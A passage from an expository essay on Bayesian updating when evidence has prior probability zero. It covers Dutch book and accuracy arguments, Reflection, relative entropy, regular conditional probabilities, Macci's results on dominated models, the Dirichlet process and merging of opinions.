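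| | Wool, Drew guilty | Wool, Drew innocent | Cotton, Drew guilty | Cotton, Drew innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives away the Drew ticket** | −£1 | 0 | −£1 | 0 |
| **Buys the wool ticket** | +10p | +10p | −10p | −10p |
| **Buys the Drew ticket back** | +80p | −20p | no trade | no trade |
| **Total** | −10p | −10p | −£1.10 | −10p |

Giving the Drew ticket away and buying it back costs her 20p if the fibre is wool. The wool ticket moves half of that loss to the case where the fibre is cotton. In general, if an event's probability rises from zero to q on evidence with prior probability p, the bookmaker can use a £1 ticket to take at least p × q pounds from her, here 1/2 × 0.2, or 10p. Even if she rejects bets she thinks merely fair and insists on an expected profit of a penny from each trade, she still loses at least 7p.

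Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, describes the general form of the argument, which works against any planned departure from Bayes' rule, whether or not it involves a zero probability. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that the argument doesn't work against a person who plans to condition, provided the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

The bookmaker must be able to plan his bets in advance, knowing no more than the detective does. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows why with the example of a person whose probability for an event falls from 0.6 to 0.4. She might pay 60p for a £1 ticket on the event, and later 60p for a £1 ticket against it. She is then certain to lose 20p, but nobody would conclude that she was wrong to change her mind, because the bookmaker could not have known that she would. The detective is vulnerable because the bookmaker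 knows her plan. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* likewise argues that a person is vulnerable if she follows a rule other than conditioning that she fixed beforehand, but not simply because she picks new probabilities after seeing the evidence. So if the detective had no plan, and 0.2 merely struck her as right when she read the report, she would break the constraint, but the bookmaker would have no way to guarantee that she lost money.

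His strategy can also fail if the laboratory makes mistakes. Suppose the fibre is wool but the laboratory reports cotton, and the detective believes it. She makes 10p on the wool ticket and never buys the Drew ticket back, so she makes an overall profit if Drew is innocent. Rescorla proved a version of the theorem that allows for false evidence. Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* that the bookmaker in this version offers the same later bets whatever the person has come to believe.

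In the detective's case, he can start by buying from her a ticket that pays only if the fibre is wool and Drew is guilty. After the laboratory reports, whatever the result, he offers to sell the ticket back for 20p, with a refund if the fibre is cotton. If she then believes the fibre is wool, she considers the price fair. If she believes it is cotton, she expects a refund and has no objection. Together with the wool ticket, these trades cost her exactly 10p, whatever the fibre is, whether or not Drew is guilty, and whatever the laboratory reported.

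### Evidence with probability zero

Now suppose the detective is certain that the fibre is cotton, but would still raise her probability that Drew is guilty to 0.2 if it turned out to be wool. She will give away the Drew ticket as before, and buy it back for 20p if the fibre is wool. But she will pay nothing for a ticket on wool, so she breaks even if the fibre is cotton and Drew is innocent. The sure loss, p × q, is now zero, however large the stakes.

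The bookmaker can still arrange that she might lose and cannot win, which is a *weak* Dutch book. Pettigrew's results show why this does not rescue the argument. He proved that a person avoids a sure loss exactly when her prior is a weighted average of her possible posteriors, with weights that may be zero. To avoid weak books as well, she needs every weight to be positive. If she is certain of cotton, her posterior after a report of wool must have weight zero, because it gives wool probability 1 and her prior gives it 0. She is therefore open to a weak book even if she plans to leave Drew at zero. So weak books cannot show that she should obey the constraint after null evidence, because they count equally against obeying it and breaking it. (They count against assigning zero to anything possible, which some philosophers take as a reason never to do so. Rescorla agrees with Alan Hájek that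 a weak book is not worrying in itself.)

Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, found the same limit for a person who learns in several steps. She avoids a sure loss exactly when she follows Bayes' rule wherever it applies. They then tried a stricter test, which averages her winnings over all the situations she might have been in. In their example, Larry wants to see fireworks at the square, the marina or the park, and takes whichever bus comes first. If he finds nothing at the marina, he bets on the square. If he finds nothing at the square, he bets on the park, and if he finds nothing at the park, he bets on the marina. He wins 9 if his bet is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, he wins 9 after taking one of the two wrong buses and loses 10 after taking the other, so on average he loses.

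This test restricts beliefs after null evidence, but it does not extend the constraint to them. To pass, a person must behave as if she had a ranked list of priors and always conditioned the first one that gave a positive probability to what she had learned. The detective's second prior could give Drew any probability.

### Are bets beside the point?

David Christensen objected that losing bets is a practical misfortune, and that a person can be exposed to it over time without having irrational beliefs. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher added that someone who saw the losses coming would refuse the bets (Rescorla thinks Skyrms answered them convincingly). Catonini and Lanzani answer the general worry by saying that hardly anyone now takes the bookmaker literally. On the usual reading, his bets only reveal a flaw in the person's beliefs. The detective's flaw would be that she values the same bet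 in two ways. She now thinks a bet on Drew is worthless even supposing the fibre is wool, but she plans to value it at 20p as soon as she learns that it is wool.

We can also make the argument without money. We score the detective's probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. We add up her errors on two propositions, "the fibre is wool" and "the fibre is wool and Drew is guilty", before and after a correct report. We then compare her with a colleague who starts at 0.49 for the first proposition and 0.0735 for the second. If the fibre is wool, the colleague conditions and moves to 0.0735/0.49, or 0.15, for Drew's guilt.

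| Total error | Wool, Drew guilty | Wool, Drew innocent | Cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detective** | 1.890 | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| **Colleague** | 1.841 | 0.288 | 0.246 |

R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew proved that if a person plans to depart from conditioning and her evidence is true, a colleague can always be more accurate than she is in every case. Pettigrew extended the proof to evidence that may be false. In that version, a colleague can be sure to do better exactly when the person's prior is not a weighted average of her possible posteriors. A weight can again be zero, so this argument has the same limit as the one about sure losses.

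The colleague does better partly by giving Drew a positive probability from the start. If the detective had abandoned her plan but left Drew at zero, her error would have risen from 1.89 to 2.25 in the case where the fibre is wool and Drew is guilty. So the accuracy argument shows that her prior and her plan do not fit together, but not which of them she should change. The betting argument does not settle this either, because if she thinks a wool fibre would make Drew's guilt 20 per cent likely, she can protect herself from the bookmaker by giving Drew at least 10 per cent now. Neither argument supports her decision to rule Drew out.

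### Choices that conflict with earlier choices

Economists usually defend Bayes' rule by considering choices in general and asking whether a person will still want to carry out a plan when the time comes. Suppose someone offers the detective the right to buy a £1 ticket on Drew for 10p if the fibre is wool. Beforehand, she thinks using this right would waste 10p with probability 1/2, so she would pay up to 5p to prevent herself from using it. But if the fibre is wool, she will value the ticket at 20p and buy it.

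She violates *dynamic consistency*. As stated in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating* (Luo and Qian, 2022), this axiom applies to any non-null evidence E and any two options that have the same results if E is false. A person should prefer one option to the other after learning E exactly when she preferred it before. The axiom does not mention sure losses, so a person can violate it even if no bookmaker ever exploits her.

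Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, kept all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two options depends only on the states in which their results differ. They also assumed that a person's preferences reflect some kind of beliefs about what is likely, though not necessarily probabilities. They showed that if such a person can update in a dynamically consistent way, she must have a unique prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, later derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from weak axioms about preferences. Another axiom in this literature, *consequentialism*, requires a person who has learned E to ignore what her options would have yielded if E had been false.

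Dynamic consistency has to exclude null evidence. If the detective is certain that the fibre is cotton, she is indifferent between any two options that differ only if it is wool. If dynamic consistency applied to null evidence, she would have to stay indifferent after learning that the fibre was wool, even between winning £1,000 and losing £1,000. Nobody has such preferences, so economists who want a theory of choice after null evidence need a further principle.

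### Expecting to change one's mind

The detective thinks she is equally likely to end up giving Drew a probability of 0.2 or 0. On average, she expects to give Drew 0.1, although she gives Drew 0 today. This mismatch violates Bas van Fraassen's principle of *Reflection*, a special case of the averaging condition in Huttegger's theorem. Under Reflection, a person's probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities she might have for it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Probabilities are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every one with positive weight is zero. In Huttegger's words, "you should not expect to learn things that currently have probability zero".

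As a general principle, though, Reflection is false. A man who is about to drink ten glasses of wine may expect to be sure by midnight that he can drive home safely, but that gives him no reason to be sure of it now. Yet a bookmaker who knows his habits can make a Dutch book against him in the same way as against the detective. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* asks whether we should therefore give up all Dutch book arguments about betting over time, including Lewis's.

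Briggs thinks we can keep Lewis's argument, because some Dutch books reveal incoherence and others reveal only that a person doubts her own future judgement. The drinker has one consistent opinion about drunk driving and expects to lose it, whereas the detective already holds two opinions about what a wool fibre would show. Briggs offers a test to distinguish these two kinds of case. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* replies that the test sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. The detective and the drinker seem easy to classify without the test, but a defender of Lewis's argument needs some way to classify the harder cases.

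Gallow's objection is more fundamental, because in his case conditioning itself leads to a sure loss. An object in a closed room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and a visitor gives each probability 1/3. She knows that inside she will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere, and nothing more. These two pieces of evidence overlap, because both are true of a green sphere. If she conditions, either one will raise her probability for a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy from her, for 33p, a ticket that pays £1 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back for 50p whatever she learns. She cannot solve the problem by moving to 1/2 before she goes in, because she would then expect to reach 2/3 inside, and if she moved to 2/3 she would expect to reach 4/5. The same problem arises at every starting probability except 0 and 1.

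Lewis would have said that an ideal reasoner's evidence describes her whole experience in full detail, so two possible pieces of evidence never overlap. Gallow finds this unrealistic, since someone who looks at the night sky does not learn that 1,157 stars are in view. Matthias Hild responds instead that the visitor should condition on having learned "green", not just on the object's being green. Suppose that if the object were a green sphere, she would be equally likely to learn "green" or "sphere". If it were a green cube, she would be certain to learn "green". So on learning "green" she should give the cube 2/3 and the green sphere 1/3, and on learning "sphere" she should give the blue sphere 2/3 and the green sphere 1/3. Either way, her probability for a green sphere does not change, and the bookmaker gets nothing.

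Gallow concludes that the betting argument cannot support conditioning in general. Whether a response avoids a sure loss depends on what else the person might have learned, while conditioning depends only on her prior and what she did learn. But his case does not undermine the constraint. By Pettigrew's theorem, the visitor avoids a sure loss only if her prior is a weighted average of her two posteriors. Both weights must be positive, since only "green" leaves the cube possible and only "sphere" leaves the blue sphere possible. Any event with probability zero in her prior must then have probability zero in both posteriors. So every rule that protects her from a sure loss obeys the constraint, even though conditioning on the object's colour or shape does not protect her.

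### Changing as little as possible

A person should presumably not change her beliefs more than the evidence requires. To apply this idea, we need to measure the size of a change, and statisticians often use *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, give the formula, which for a finite list of states is

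D(Q‖P) = the sum over all states s of Q(s) × log(Q(s)/P(s)),

where P is the prior and Q the posterior. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. When the detective conditioned on the thief's being left-handed, each surviving suspect's probability rose by a factor of 1.25, so the change was log 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

Now suppose she raises Drew's probability to 0.2 and reduces everyone else's in proportion. If Drew started at one in a million, the change is about 3.3 bits. If Drew started at one in a billion, it is about 5.3 bits. Each further factor of a thousand adds only about two bits. But if Drew started at zero, raising Drew breaks the constraint, and the change is infinite because the formula divides by zero. Someone who wanted to keep changes small would therefore never break the constraint if she had a finite alternative.

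This result depends on how we measure change. Instead of relative entropy, we could use the largest difference a change makes to the probability of any event. By that measure, raising Drew from 0 to 0.2 is as large a change as conditioning on left-handedness, since both make a difference of 0.2. Or we could keep relative entropy but swap the prior and posterior in the formula. Raising Drew is then a change of 0.32 bits, while conditioning is an infinite change because it takes Clark from 0.2 to zero, so someone who used this formula would forbid ordinary learning and allow the detective's plan.

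So the argument needs an independent reason for using relative entropy in its usual direction. Shore and Johnson derived the rule of minimising relative entropy in that direction from four axioms, which Duersch and Catanach summarise. Updating should give a unique result, should not depend on the choice of coordinates, and should treat independent matters the same way whether one takes them together or separately. The fourth axiom requires that conditioning on part of the space and then updating give the same result as updating first and then conditioning. These requirements are reasonable, but the last already relies on conditioning, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that conditioning is the right way to learn.

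Minimising relative entropy also gives no guidance after null evidence. If the detective was certain of cotton and learns that the fibre is wool, every posterior that fits the evidence is infinitely far from her prior, so none of them is the smallest change.

### Losing a certainty

The traveller to Shangri-La breaks the constraint when her probability for having come by sea goes from zero on the mountain road to 1/2 on arrival. She foresees this change while still on the road, which seems to make her easy to exploit. On the road she will give away a ticket that pays £1 if she came by sea, and in Shangri-La she will buy it back for 50p. While on the road, she would pay to stop herself from buying it back. She also violates Reflection, since she expects to give probability 1/2 to something she now knows to be false.

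But staying certain would be worse for her. A traveller who came by sea would have the same apparent memories, and would be certain of a falsehood if she trusted them. The usual reply is that this is a case of lost evidence, which the constraint does not cover. Huttegger notes that philosophers often restrict Reflection to gains of information for the same reason.

The details of the bet support this reply. Gallow points out that a Dutch book does not count against a person if the bookmaker has evidence she lacks, just as victims of insider trading need not be irrational. In Shangri-La, the bookmaker has to know which ticket to sell back. He cannot tell if he has lost track of the route, as she has. If he has kept a note of it, he has evidence she lacks, and she could learn the route by reading the note.

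It is still slightly odd to say that she has forgotten something, because her memory of the mountains is intact and accurate, and she has lost only her reason to trust it. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* maintains that cases like this one do not require us to depart from conditioning. One way this could be true is if we take her probabilities from before the coin toss, when she gave each route 1/2, and condition them on everything she can tell at each later moment. On the road she can see mountains, which rules out the sea. In Shangri-La she can tell only that she seems to remember mountains, which was certain to happen by either route, so her probability for each route returns to 1/2. Neither result gives positive probability to anything she ruled out before the toss. The constraint fails only if we treat her beliefs on the road as the prior for her beliefs on arrival.

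People can also lose evidence while remembering everything. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, and she can cease to know something when new evidence gives her reason to doubt it. She then loses that piece of evidence, and its probability can fall below 1. Isaac Levi treats giving up a certainty as a separate step from acquiring one and holds that it must be justified separately. Conditioning describes only how certainties are acquired. Rescorla mentions Michael Titelbaum's formal framework, which allows for lost certainties, though Titelbaum admits that it does not fully analyse cases in which later evidence destroys an earlier certainty.

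The detective was in this position when the laboratory admitted examining the wrong glove, after its report had led her to rule out Clark. Suppose she had always thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the laboratory would withdraw the report, and had planned to put Clark back at 0.2 if it did. A bookmaker could then have taken a penny from her for certain on a £1 ticket, and more with higher stakes. Someone who thinks she may later have good reason to give up a certainty should not be certain in the first place, so the detective should have left Clark some probability when she first read the report. If she had given a withdrawal zero probability, she would have been safe from a sure loss, and none of the four arguments would have restricted what she could believe about Clark or Drew after the report was withdrawn.

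## Does the constraint survive exact measurements on a continuous scale?

So far, null evidence has come only from mistakes, as it would if the detective were certain that the fibre was cotton and turned out to be wrong. When a quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, every exact measurement is null evidence, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose an engineer thinks the water in a tank is equally likely to stand at any height between 0 and 1 metre. She then gives probability zero to every exact height, including the true one. A different prior would not help much, as *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) shows with a short proof. Among mutually exclusive events, at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have probability 1/3 or more, and in general at most n can have probability 1/n or more. Every event with positive probability has probability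 at least 1/n for some n, so only countably many of the events can have positive probability. But there are uncountably many heights, so any real-valued prior must give probability zero to all but countably many of them.

### Exact and noisy readings

Suppose the engineer's gauge shows the exact height, and it reads 0.4. She becomes certain that the height is 0.4, which she had given probability 0. Any other reading would have had the same effect, so all her possible posteriors break the constraint. Each is also *singular* with respect to the prior, meaning it gives probability 1 to an event that had probability 0.

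Yet these posteriors average to the prior. Take the event that the height is below 0.3. She will become certain of it if the reading is below 0.3, which has probability 0.3, and certain of its negation otherwise, so on average she expects to give it 0.3. Huttegger's averaging condition implied the constraint only for posteriors with positive weight, and here every posterior has weight zero. (For the same reason, a condition on the average posterior, such as Molavi's, need not hold for the individual posteriors.)

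Null evidence does not always break the constraint. Suppose instead that the gauge can be off by up to 5 centimetres in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A reading of 0.4 leaves the engineer with a uniform distribution between 0.35 and 0.45. This reading also had prior probability zero, so the ratio formula is still undefined. But her posterior obeys the constraint because it has a density relative to the prior, equal to 10 inside the range and 0 outside it, so no event becomes more than ten times as probable as before. She would have reached the same posterior by conditioning on the event that the height is between 0.35 and 0.45, which had prior probability 0.1.

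Statisticians calculate such posteriors with a version of Bayes' rule for densities, which Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain and defend:

q(x | y) = p(x) f(y | x) / ∫ p(x′) f(y | x′) dx′.

Here p is the prior density of the height and f(y | x) is the density of the reading y when the height is x. The rule multiplies p by f(y | x) and rescales the result, so an event with prior probability zero still has probability zero after the reading.

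The noisy reading changes the engineer's beliefs by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, as measured by relative entropy, and each further decimal place of accuracy would add another 3.3 bits. An exact reading changes them by an infinite amount. *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) treats this as a reason to prefer models that obey the constraint. In such models, if the prior gives probability 1 to some property of the unknown quantity, the posterior does too. Only infinitely informative data could change that, and such data would be unnatural in most applications.

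### A posterior for every possible reading

To describe these cases in general, we need something to replace the ratio formula. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, defined the posteriors for all possible readings together. Let X be the height and Y the reading, let M be the distribution of readings the engineer expects, and let Q_y be her posterior after the reading y. The posteriors must satisfy

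P(X in A and Y in B) = ∫_B Q_y(A) dM(y)

for every set A of heights and every set B of readings. The right-hand side adds up her posterior probabilities for A over the readings in B, weighted by how likely those readings are. If B contains a single reading with positive probability, the equation reduces to the ratio formula.

Mathematicians call such a family of posteriors a *regular conditional probability*. One exists for all the spaces that statisticians normally use. Yan and colleagues explain that any two families that satisfy the equation agree except on a set of readings with probability zero.

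### One null event at a time

Kolmogorov's equation protects any null event that the engineer picks in advance. Let A be an event with P(A) = 0, and let B be the set of all readings. The left-hand side is then P(A), so

∫ Q_y(A) dM(y) = 0.

As under Reflection, if Q_y(A) averages to zero, it must be zero for *almost every* reading, meaning all readings outside some set of probability zero. The engineer gives probability zero to a height of exactly 0.5, so she can be sure with probability 1 that she will still give it zero after she looks at the gauge. The same holds for the event that the height is a rational number, since the rational numbers have total length zero. It also holds for any countable list of null events all at once, because countably many sets of probability zero still have probability zero when combined.

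She cannot extend this to all null events at once, because the exceptional readings depend on the event. The exceptional reading is 0.5 for a height of exactly 0.5, and 0.4 for a height of exactly 0.4. There are uncountably many such events, and their exceptional readings cover the whole scale. So she is sure of each null event that it will stay null, but also sure that some null event will not.

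The bookmaker faces the same difficulty. The engineer will give him a ticket that pays £1 if the height is exactly 0.5, and she will buy it back for £1 if the gauge reads 0.5. But he has to choose the height before the reading, and he will almost certainly choose the wrong one. If he took a free ticket on every height, he would be certain to collect £1 even if she never looked at the gauge, so her loss would not depend on how she updates.

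What the engineer rules out before the reading may therefore differ from what she rules out after it, even though she follows Kolmogorov's equation throughout. In *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, the economists Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) needed this distinction to define common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) when there are infinitely many states. They count a person as knowing an event if her posterior probability for it is 1, and they add to her information only those null events that have posterior probability zero in every state. With an exact gauge, only the empty event qualifies, because any other event contains some height, and a reading of that height would make the event certain.

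This distinction is easy to overlook in a proof. Newman (2023), in *Self-conditionally trivial sub-sigma-algebras*, finds the mistake in a common proof of the Ergodic Decomposition Theorem, a result about splitting a random system into parts that cannot be split further. The proof shows that a property holds with probability 1 for each event in a collection, then assumes that with probability 1 it holds for all of them at once, although there may be a continuum of events. *On the Generative Utility of Cyclic Conditionals* (2021) takes the same step in arguing that conditional distributions are absolutely continuous whenever the joint distribution is. That conclusion is true but needs a different proof.

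### The dividing line

Consider two ways of generating a height and a reading. In the first, we draw the pair from their joint distribution J, so that the reading depends on the height in whatever way the gauge works. In the second, we draw the height from the prior P and, independently, a reading from M. This gives the product of the two marginal distributions, written P × M. Macci (1997), in *On prior distributions which give rise to a dominated Bayesian experiment*, states the result that separates the exact gauge from the noisy one:

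Let P be the prior distribution of the unknown quantity, M the distribution of the reading, J their joint distribution, and Q_y the posterior after reading y. Then Q_y is absolutely continuous with respect to P for almost every y if and only if J is absolutely continuous with respect to P × M.

We can picture the pairs as points in a square, with heights along one side and readings along the other. If the gauge is exact, all of J's probability lies on the diagonal, which has zero area and therefore zero probability under P × M. If the gauge is noisy, J's probability lies across a band of positive area around the diagonal.

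To prove the "if" direction, suppose J is absolutely continuous with respect to P × M. The Radon–Nikodym theorem then says that J has a density g(x, y) relative to P × M, so that

J(A × B) = ∫_B [ ∫_A g(x, y) dP(x) ] dM(y).

The inner integral satisfies Kolmogorov's equation, so it can serve as Q_y(A). If P(A) = 0, this integral is zero because it is taken over a null event. The same function g works for every A, so the exceptional readings no longer depend on the event. Any other family of posteriors that satisfies the equation agrees with this one for almost every reading.

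For the "only if" direction, suppose the posterior obeys the constraint after almost every reading. Let C be any set of pairs with probability zero under P × M, and let C_y be the set of heights that C pairs with the reading y. That probability is the average of P(C_y) over all readings, so P(C_y) = 0 for almost every y. By the constraint, Q_y(C_y) = 0 for almost every y. Since J(C) is the average of Q_y(C_y), J(C) = 0. This argument applies the constraint to a different null event C_y for each reading, so it would not work if we knew only that each fixed null event stays null. When the gauge is exact and C is the diagonal, C_y contains only the height y, which is the null event that becomes certain after the reading y.

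Macci gives a third equivalent condition that is often the easiest to check: for almost every height, the distribution of readings at that height must be absolutely continuous with respect to M. This always holds in a *dominated* model, where the distributions of readings at all heights are absolutely continuous with respect to a single measure, such as length. The noisy gauge gives a dominated model, so the constraint holds for almost every reading, whatever the engineer's prior. The exact gauge gives an undominated model because each height makes a different reading certain. The constraint would still hold for the exact gauge if her prior gave all its probability to a countable set of heights, because the true height would almost certainly have had positive probability before the reading.

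Some noisy measurements still violate the constraint. Suppose that half the time the gauge shows the exact height, half the time it shows a random number between 0 and 1, and the engineer cannot tell which. After a reading of 0.4, she gives probability 1/2 to a height of exactly 0.4 and spreads the other half evenly over the whole range, so her posterior is partly singular with respect to her prior. Macci (1996), in *On the Lebesgue decomposition of the posterior distribution*, proved that the singular parts of the posteriors depend only on the singular parts of the distributions of readings. Here, those parts come from the exact readings.

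### The Dirichlet process

Bayesian statisticians have used an undominated model since 1973, when Thomas Ferguson published his work on the *Dirichlet process*. It is a prior for cases where the unknown is itself a probability distribution F, such as the distribution of daily rainfall in a town, and the statistician does not want to assume that F has any particular shape. She chooses a base distribution H, which is her initial guess at F, and a number q, which is how many observations she thinks the guess is worth. *Wasserstein posterior contraction rates in non-dominated Bayesian nonparametric models* (2022) gives the formula for her predictions. After n observations, her probability that the next one falls in a set A is

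q/(q + n) × H(A) + n/(q + n) × (the proportion of past observations in A).

Suppose H is continuous, q is 4, and exactly 3.7 millimetres of rain falls on the first day. Her probability that exactly 3.7 millimetres will fall on the second day rises from zero to 1/5. Her beliefs about F change even more. Under a Dirichlet process, she is certain that F puts all its probability on countably many values, but because H is continuous, any particular number initially has probability zero of being one of them. After the first day, she is certain that 3.7 is one. The same would have happened with any other amount of rain, so her posterior is singular with respect to her prior whatever she observes.

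Macci shows that the constraint holds with probability 1 if the base distribution H is discrete and fails with probability 1 if H is continuous. If H is a mixture of the two, the result depends on the data. For example, if H gives probability 0.6 to a completely dry day and spreads the other 0.4 continuously over positive amounts of rain, the first observation breaks the constraint only if it rains.

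The posterior has no density relative to the prior, so the statistician cannot calculate it by multiplying the prior by a likelihood, as *On the Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Dirichlet process* (2020) points out. She can instead use Ferguson's result that the posterior is another Dirichlet process, whose base includes the new observation. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) still uses the model, for economic data, because it does not smooth across regions. As q shrinks towards zero, the probability of a region comes to depend only on the data inside it. The same lack of smoothing explains why 3.7 millimetres gains a probability of 1/5 in the example while amounts very close to it gain nothing.

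### Does anyone measure exactly?

A real rain gauge might round to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, so a reading of 3.7 means only that the rainfall was between 3.65 and 3.75. That range had positive probability, so the statistician can condition on it without breaking the constraint. If the engineer's gauge gives the height to k decimal places, a reading between the ends of the scale makes no event more than 10ᵏ times as probable as before. The constraint holds at every finite level of precision and fails only in the limit of exact measurement.

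Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (*How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, 2023) think it best to treat continuous probability as an approximation to something discrete, because all measurements have finite accuracy. They also write that the posterior is "always absolutely continuous with respect to the prior". This is true for the dominated models they discuss and for any data that an instrument has rounded, but not for the Dirichlet process with a continuous base measure and exact data. Macci and Spizzichino (*What about the posterior distributions when the model is non-dominated?*, 2015) warn statisticians not to dismiss such cases as interesting only to mathematicians.

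Breaking the constraint matters in practice because the posteriors can be unstable. Lasanen (2011), in *Posterior convergence for approximated unknowns in non-Gaussian statistical inverse problems*, studied observations that consist of a signal plus independent noise. In that setting, if the posteriors break the constraint, the posterior probability of some event must jump as the observation changes. With the exact gauge, the engineer's probability that the height is at most 0.5 is 1 if the reading is 0.5 and 0 if it is 0.5001. With the noisy gauge, it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the reading rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Rounding the data would restore the constraint, but the engineer's conclusions could still depend heavily on the last digit.

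### Which posterior?

Kolmogorov's equation lets a person change the posteriors on any set of readings with probability zero. If each individual reading has probability zero, the equation therefore allows any posterior after a particular reading. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with the time someone waits for a bus. They take the usual posteriors for the rate of arrival, replace the one for a wait of exactly 42 with an arbitrary distribution, and still satisfy the equation. They consider the change trivial because a wait of exactly 42 has probability zero. Lasanen is less comfortable with this freedom, since two Bayesians with the same prior and the same data could in principle reach different posteriors.

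When the gauge is exact, the constraint fails after almost every reading. This freedom doesn't change that, because it lets the engineer alter her posteriors only on a set of readings with probability zero. It does allow absurd choices, such as concluding from a reading of 0.4, and only from that reading, that the height is 0.9. Brandenburger and Dekel exclude such cases by requiring posteriors to be *proper*, which means that a person must give probability 1 to whatever she has learned, even if it had prior probability zero. This requirement determines her posterior completely when the gauge is exact, but not when the evidence leaves several possibilities open.

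The standard example is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, which *The axiomatic melting pot* traces to Joseph Bertrand. Someone chooses a point at random on a globe, with equal areas equally likely, and we learn that it lies on a particular great circle through the poles. The probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator then depends on how we learned this, even though the prior and the circle are the same. If we measured the point's longitude, we can approximate the circle by thin wedges between neighbouring meridians. Half the area of these wedges lies within 30 degrees of the equator, where they are widest, so the probability is 1/2. If we measured the point's distance from the circle, we can approximate the circle by a thin band of constant width. A third of the circle lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/3.

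Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated event of probability zero. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Émile Borel had asked for a realistic description of the measurement, in which the possible results have positive probability. Yan and colleagues likewise condition on a measured variable instead of a bare event, so we have to know what was measured, not just that the point is on the circle. Hájek concludes instead that conditional probabilities should be basic, not defined as ratios of unconditional ones. But the choice between 1/2 and 1/3 makes no difference to the constraint, because either way we give probability 1 to a circle that has no area and so had probability zero before.

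## What does a mistaken zero cost, and can one avoid assigning it?

The engineer assigned probability zero to the true height of the water, and this did her no harm because the exact gauge made her certain of it anyway. But no gauge shows a coin's chance of landing heads, so people have to infer it from the tosses. If someone assigns probability zero to the true chance and everything near it, conditioning on the tosses will never correct the mistake.

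### The wrong coin

Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, and gives each probability 1/2. In fact the chance is 0.8. Each head multiplies her odds on 0.6 against 0.5 by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Since four tosses in five land heads, the logarithm of her odds rises on average by

0.8 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.101

per toss. The odds themselves therefore grow by a factor of about e^0.101, or 1.11, per toss. After 100 tosses with 80 heads, they are about 25,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6, and with more tosses her probability for 0.6 tends to 1.

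She ends up at 0.6 because it is closer to the true chance than her other hypothesis, 0.5. QuantEcon describes a similar case, in which the posterior settles on whichever model is closer to the truth in relative entropy. Using natural logarithms, the relative entropy of the true chance is 0.092 from 0.6 and 0.193 from 0.5, and the difference is the 0.101 in the calculation.

The gambler gets no warning, because both her hypotheses give every finite run of heads and tails some positive probability. She therefore never meets null evidence and can always apply Bayes' rule, and she becomes more and more confident. If she sells a £1 ticket on heads for 60p before every toss, she will lose 20p a toss on average for as long as she plays.

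Even a tiny prior probability for 0.8 would have let her recover. The table shows how many tosses she needs before 0.8 becomes as probable as 0.6, if she splits the rest of her prior equally between 0.5 and 0.6 and heads come up at the expected rate.

| Prior probability of 0.8 | Tosses until 0.8 is as probable as 0.6 |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 68 |
| One in a million | 143 |
| One in a billion | 219 |
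| Zero | never |

If her prior were a thousand times smaller, she would need only about 75 more tosses to reach the same odds. With a prior of one in a million on 0.8, she would favour it over 0.6 by about 17,000 to 1 after 250 tosses.

The harm doesn't come from giving zero to the exact number 0.8. If she had spread her prior evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, the exact number would again have had probability zero, but her forecast for the next toss would have converged to 0.8. She would still have been wrong about the infinite future, since she would always give probability zero to the event that the proportion of heads tends to exactly 0.8. It is hard to think of a decision that this would spoil. A zero is expensive when it covers everything near the truth as well. (In models with infinitely many unknowns, even a prior that covers the neighbourhood of the truth may not be enough, as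 Diaconis and the statistician David Freedman showed in 1986.)

Before the first toss, the gambler was certain that she would find out the true chance, but she was wrong. Her certainty is an instance of a general result that Bayesians give probability 1 to their own convergence to the truth. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, credits Clark Glymour and Earman with the complaint that such theorems describe only what Bayesians believe will happen to them.

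### Two people who see the same evidence

Bayesians also appeal to convergence when critics call their theory too subjective. People may start with different priors, they reply, but shared evidence will bring them together. The classic theorem is due to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who published it in 1962:

Let P and Q be two people's priors over infinite sequences of observations. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then as both people condition on the same observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to zero with Q-probability 1.

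Absolute continuity here relates two people's priors, whereas the constraint relates one person's posterior to her own prior. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, each person is certain that their opinions will merge. If it holds only in the direction stated, the theorem guarantees that the person with prior Q is certain that they will merge.

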